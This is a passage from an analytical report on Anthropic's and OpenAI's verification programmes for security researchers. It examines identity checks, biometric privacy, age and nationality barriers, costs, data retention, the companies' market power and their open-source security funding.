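Forum posts can't show how often OpenAI's checks fail. People approved at the first attempt rarely post about it, and one person may post several times. The South Korean applicant's case number, for example, appears in two of these discussions. With thousands of people already using Daybreak, a few dozen complaints could come from a small minority. The posts are better evidence of what happens after a failure, because OpenAI's staff publicly confirmed that they could neither explain nor override the result.

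### Whose experience is missing

The people in these accounts mostly write software, do security research or work in technology companies. Their experience is weak evidence of what happens at hospitals, community banks or water utilities, where one person may handle security alongside other duties. That person might never learn that the programmes exist, or might never ask a model for anything its safeguards would block.

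Small security firms have mostly written about being accepted. Escape, which sells automated security testing, announced that it had joined both companies' programmes in a single month. Firms have little reason to announce a rejection, which might worry their customers, so these announcements show that small vendors can get in but not how many are rejected.

In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, Secure.com, another vendor in the programme, describes its published map of members that have announced their acceptance. The map is useful for identifying some of the programme's users, but it can't replace a survey of applicants because it leaves out everyone who was refused, gave up or didn't announce their acceptance. A sound survey would randomly sample security workers, whether or not they had applied, and ask what work the models had refused, whether the workers had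 sought approval, how long it took and what they used in the meantime. It would also need enough people from small organisations to compare them with large ones.

### Passports, selfies and anonymity

Anthropic also uses Persona for its identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds applicants' selfies and images of their identity documents. Anthropic can view these through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies. It says it doesn't train models on them or share them for marketing.

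The check creates other sensitive data. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, covers templates of facial geometry, the measurements that software uses to match a selfie to a document. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that the policy also covers details such as the document's number and the holder's date of birth. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that an Illinois law allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting facial geometry data without proper consent. Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021.

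Security researchers know that people can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password, and they have had some reason to worry about Persona in particular. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 accessible Persona files were found on a US government-authorised system, although nobody has fully explained how sensitive they were. In February the chat service Discord chose Persona and then dropped it after users objected, partly because the investor Peter Thiel's firm backs Persona. Anthropic says it sets the rules for how long Persona keeps the data, but Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* observed that Anthropic's help page gives no period.

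Identity checks are less of a burden per person for organisations than for researchers who work alone and have to supply their own ID. Cornelißen advises teams to apply as an organisation so that they don't depend on individual employees' documents. Anthropic still asks the person who submits an organisation's application for a photo ID, but that one ID can cover the whole team.

Some researchers also publish under a pseudonym, perhaps because companies have threatened to sue them or because they report flaws in their own government's systems. Anthropic will hand over identity data when the law requires it. Its rule about matching names means that a researcher with years of work under a pseudonym would have to reveal who they are or leave that work out of the application. The applicants quoted above were all willing to identify themselves to the developer. People who weren't probably never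 applied, so they wouldn't appear in any count of refusals.

### Age, nationality and payment

Applying can leave teenagers worse off. OpenAI accepts only adults. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, and bans users whose identity check shows they are younger, according to Mobile ID World. A 16-year-old bug bounty hunter who applies honestly could therefore lose an ordinary account. Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping children away from exploit work, but the rule also stops young programmers from getting help with harmless code.

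Some users think an identity check can cause trouble for people because of their nationality, even if they live in a supported country. A Russian citizen in New Zealand, who paid for Claude and used it for programming, said that Anthropic suspended the account immediately after seeing a Russian passport. Russian citizens in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which relied on reporting by the Russian news site Meduza. Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens, and nobody has confirmed that nationality caused the suspensions. One user received a message attributing the suspension to usage policy violations. The suspended accounts seem to have been ordinary ones, but Russian passport holders who read these stories might hesitate to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

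The programmes are free to join, but both companies require members to have a paid product. Anthropic accepts its cheapest paid plan, Pro, for Defense Access, but Pro subscribers have to buy extra usage credits to run a Mythos model. OpenAI's individual members also have to buy a hardware security key if they don't own one. A volunteer who maintains a free program would be paying to protect other people's systems. Most professional testers could easily afford these costs, so money is probably a smaller obstacle for them than an unexplained rejection.

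### Records kept by the developer

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for unfiltered models. The monitoring records can describe unfixed flaws, so Cornelißen recommends that teams in German-speaking countries consult their data-protection and security officers before agreeing to the monitoring.

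Some organisations can't let a developer store their requests. When van de Meer applied, Anthropic excluded any organisation with a zero data retention arrangement, which prevents such storage. Anthropic has since exempted some customers. But until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, a hospital or bank that negotiated zero retention to protect patients or account holders may have to choose between that protection and access. SRLabs observes that the companies most in need of security reviews often don't use cloud models. Running an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids the problem, one of the benefits Hugging Face reported.

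The choice is even harder for a firm that tests clients' systems, because the secrets belong to the clients. The firm may need a client's consent to send them to Anthropic, as well as Anthropic's approval to do the work. Anthropic doesn't let a firm change its application after submitting it, and can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. A large consultancy can give this paperwork to a compliance department, but in a four-person firm one of the testers has to do it.

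### Whether two companies now decide who can compete

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that selective access had given the two companies a new kind of power over the security industry. Security firms, which had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, now also needed access to the best models, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios noted that the arrangement also helped the developers make money from models they considered too dangerous to release.

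Vendors already use approval as a selling point. When Hypernative (2026), which protects cryptocurrency businesses, joined Anthropic's programme, it said that such verification was "not broadly given" and that the company's record had earned it. Customers who believe this may prefer an approved vendor even if its work is no better than that of other vendors.

A one-person newsletter got into the same programme in less than four hours, which makes the claim of exclusivity look weaker. Approval at that level seems open to almost any competent defender with some public work, so it shouldn't give anyone a lasting advantage. The upper tiers matter more because they allow the offensive work that testing firms sell. A new firm that can't get Red Team Access has to compete for that work against rivals whose models write exploits for them.

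The developers also sell security products, such as Anthropic's Claude Security, so a startup that sells a code scanner may have to ask a competitor for access to its best tool. Nothing in the accounts above suggests that Anthropic has rejected an applicant for this reason. But Anthropic doesn't publish its refusals, so a rejected competitor would have trouble showing that this was why.

Open-weight models limit this power. A startup without approval can build its scanner on GLM-5.3, but will probably be some months behind its rivals. Such a scanner may be good enough for routine work but not for finding the subtle flaws that a security firm's reputation depends on. Axios suggested watching whether approved firms begin to make discoveries and products that others can't match. Nobody can tell from vulnerability counts alone whether access caused such a lead, since Anthropic chose many of the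 strongest firms to begin with.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by contrast, describes the original restriction to about 50 organisations as close to what security researchers have long asked for. Researchers who find a serious flaw tell the maker first and the public later. A developer that gives a dangerous model first to the makers of important software follows the same principle, though those makers also gain a commercial lead over everyone who has to wait.

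### What the developers offer in return

Anthropic's simplest answer to complaints about delay is its two-day target for Defense Access, which the approvals described above suggest it can meet. Customers who get Claude through a cloud provider wait longer for Mythos, about five business days after approval, and some must also complete another form and accept a separate offer. It makes sense for defenders who might need the model in an emergency to apply in advance.

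A fast decision doesn't help applicants who fail and aren't told why. Anthropic lets people contact it if their identity check keeps failing, and lets refused applicants try again. OpenAI could remove much of the frustration on its forum by telling applicants whether the problem was an unreadable document, an ineligible account or a decision about risk. Telling applicants that a photograph was blurred would reveal very little to an attacker.

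Both companies also fund open-source security. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund that gives Claude credits to organisations that fix flaws in open-source software or automate that work. Willison noted in April that Project Glasswing had already brought $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* says OpenAI's $10 million in credits might be as important as its new access for large companies, because maintainers have heavy responsibilities and few staff.

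Credits pay for a model's work but not for the person who has to check it, so the $4 million in donations may have helped an overworked maintainer more per dollar than the credits did. Anthropic also started its fund with a few large pilot grants to organisations, so someone who maintains a widely used program alone would have to benefit through one of those organisations or wait.

Smaller defenders may gain most from products that use a strong model in the background. Anthropic is working with security vendors to build Mythos into the tools hospitals, utilities and banks already use. A hospital's staff would see only the results, as with Claude Security, so Anthropic wouldn't need to vet each employee. The hospital wouldn't have to send anyone's passport to Persona or prove a history of security research. But it would depend on its vendor to get Anthropic's approval, and in a break-in like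 Hugging Face's, it could investigate only the questions the vendor had built the product to answer.
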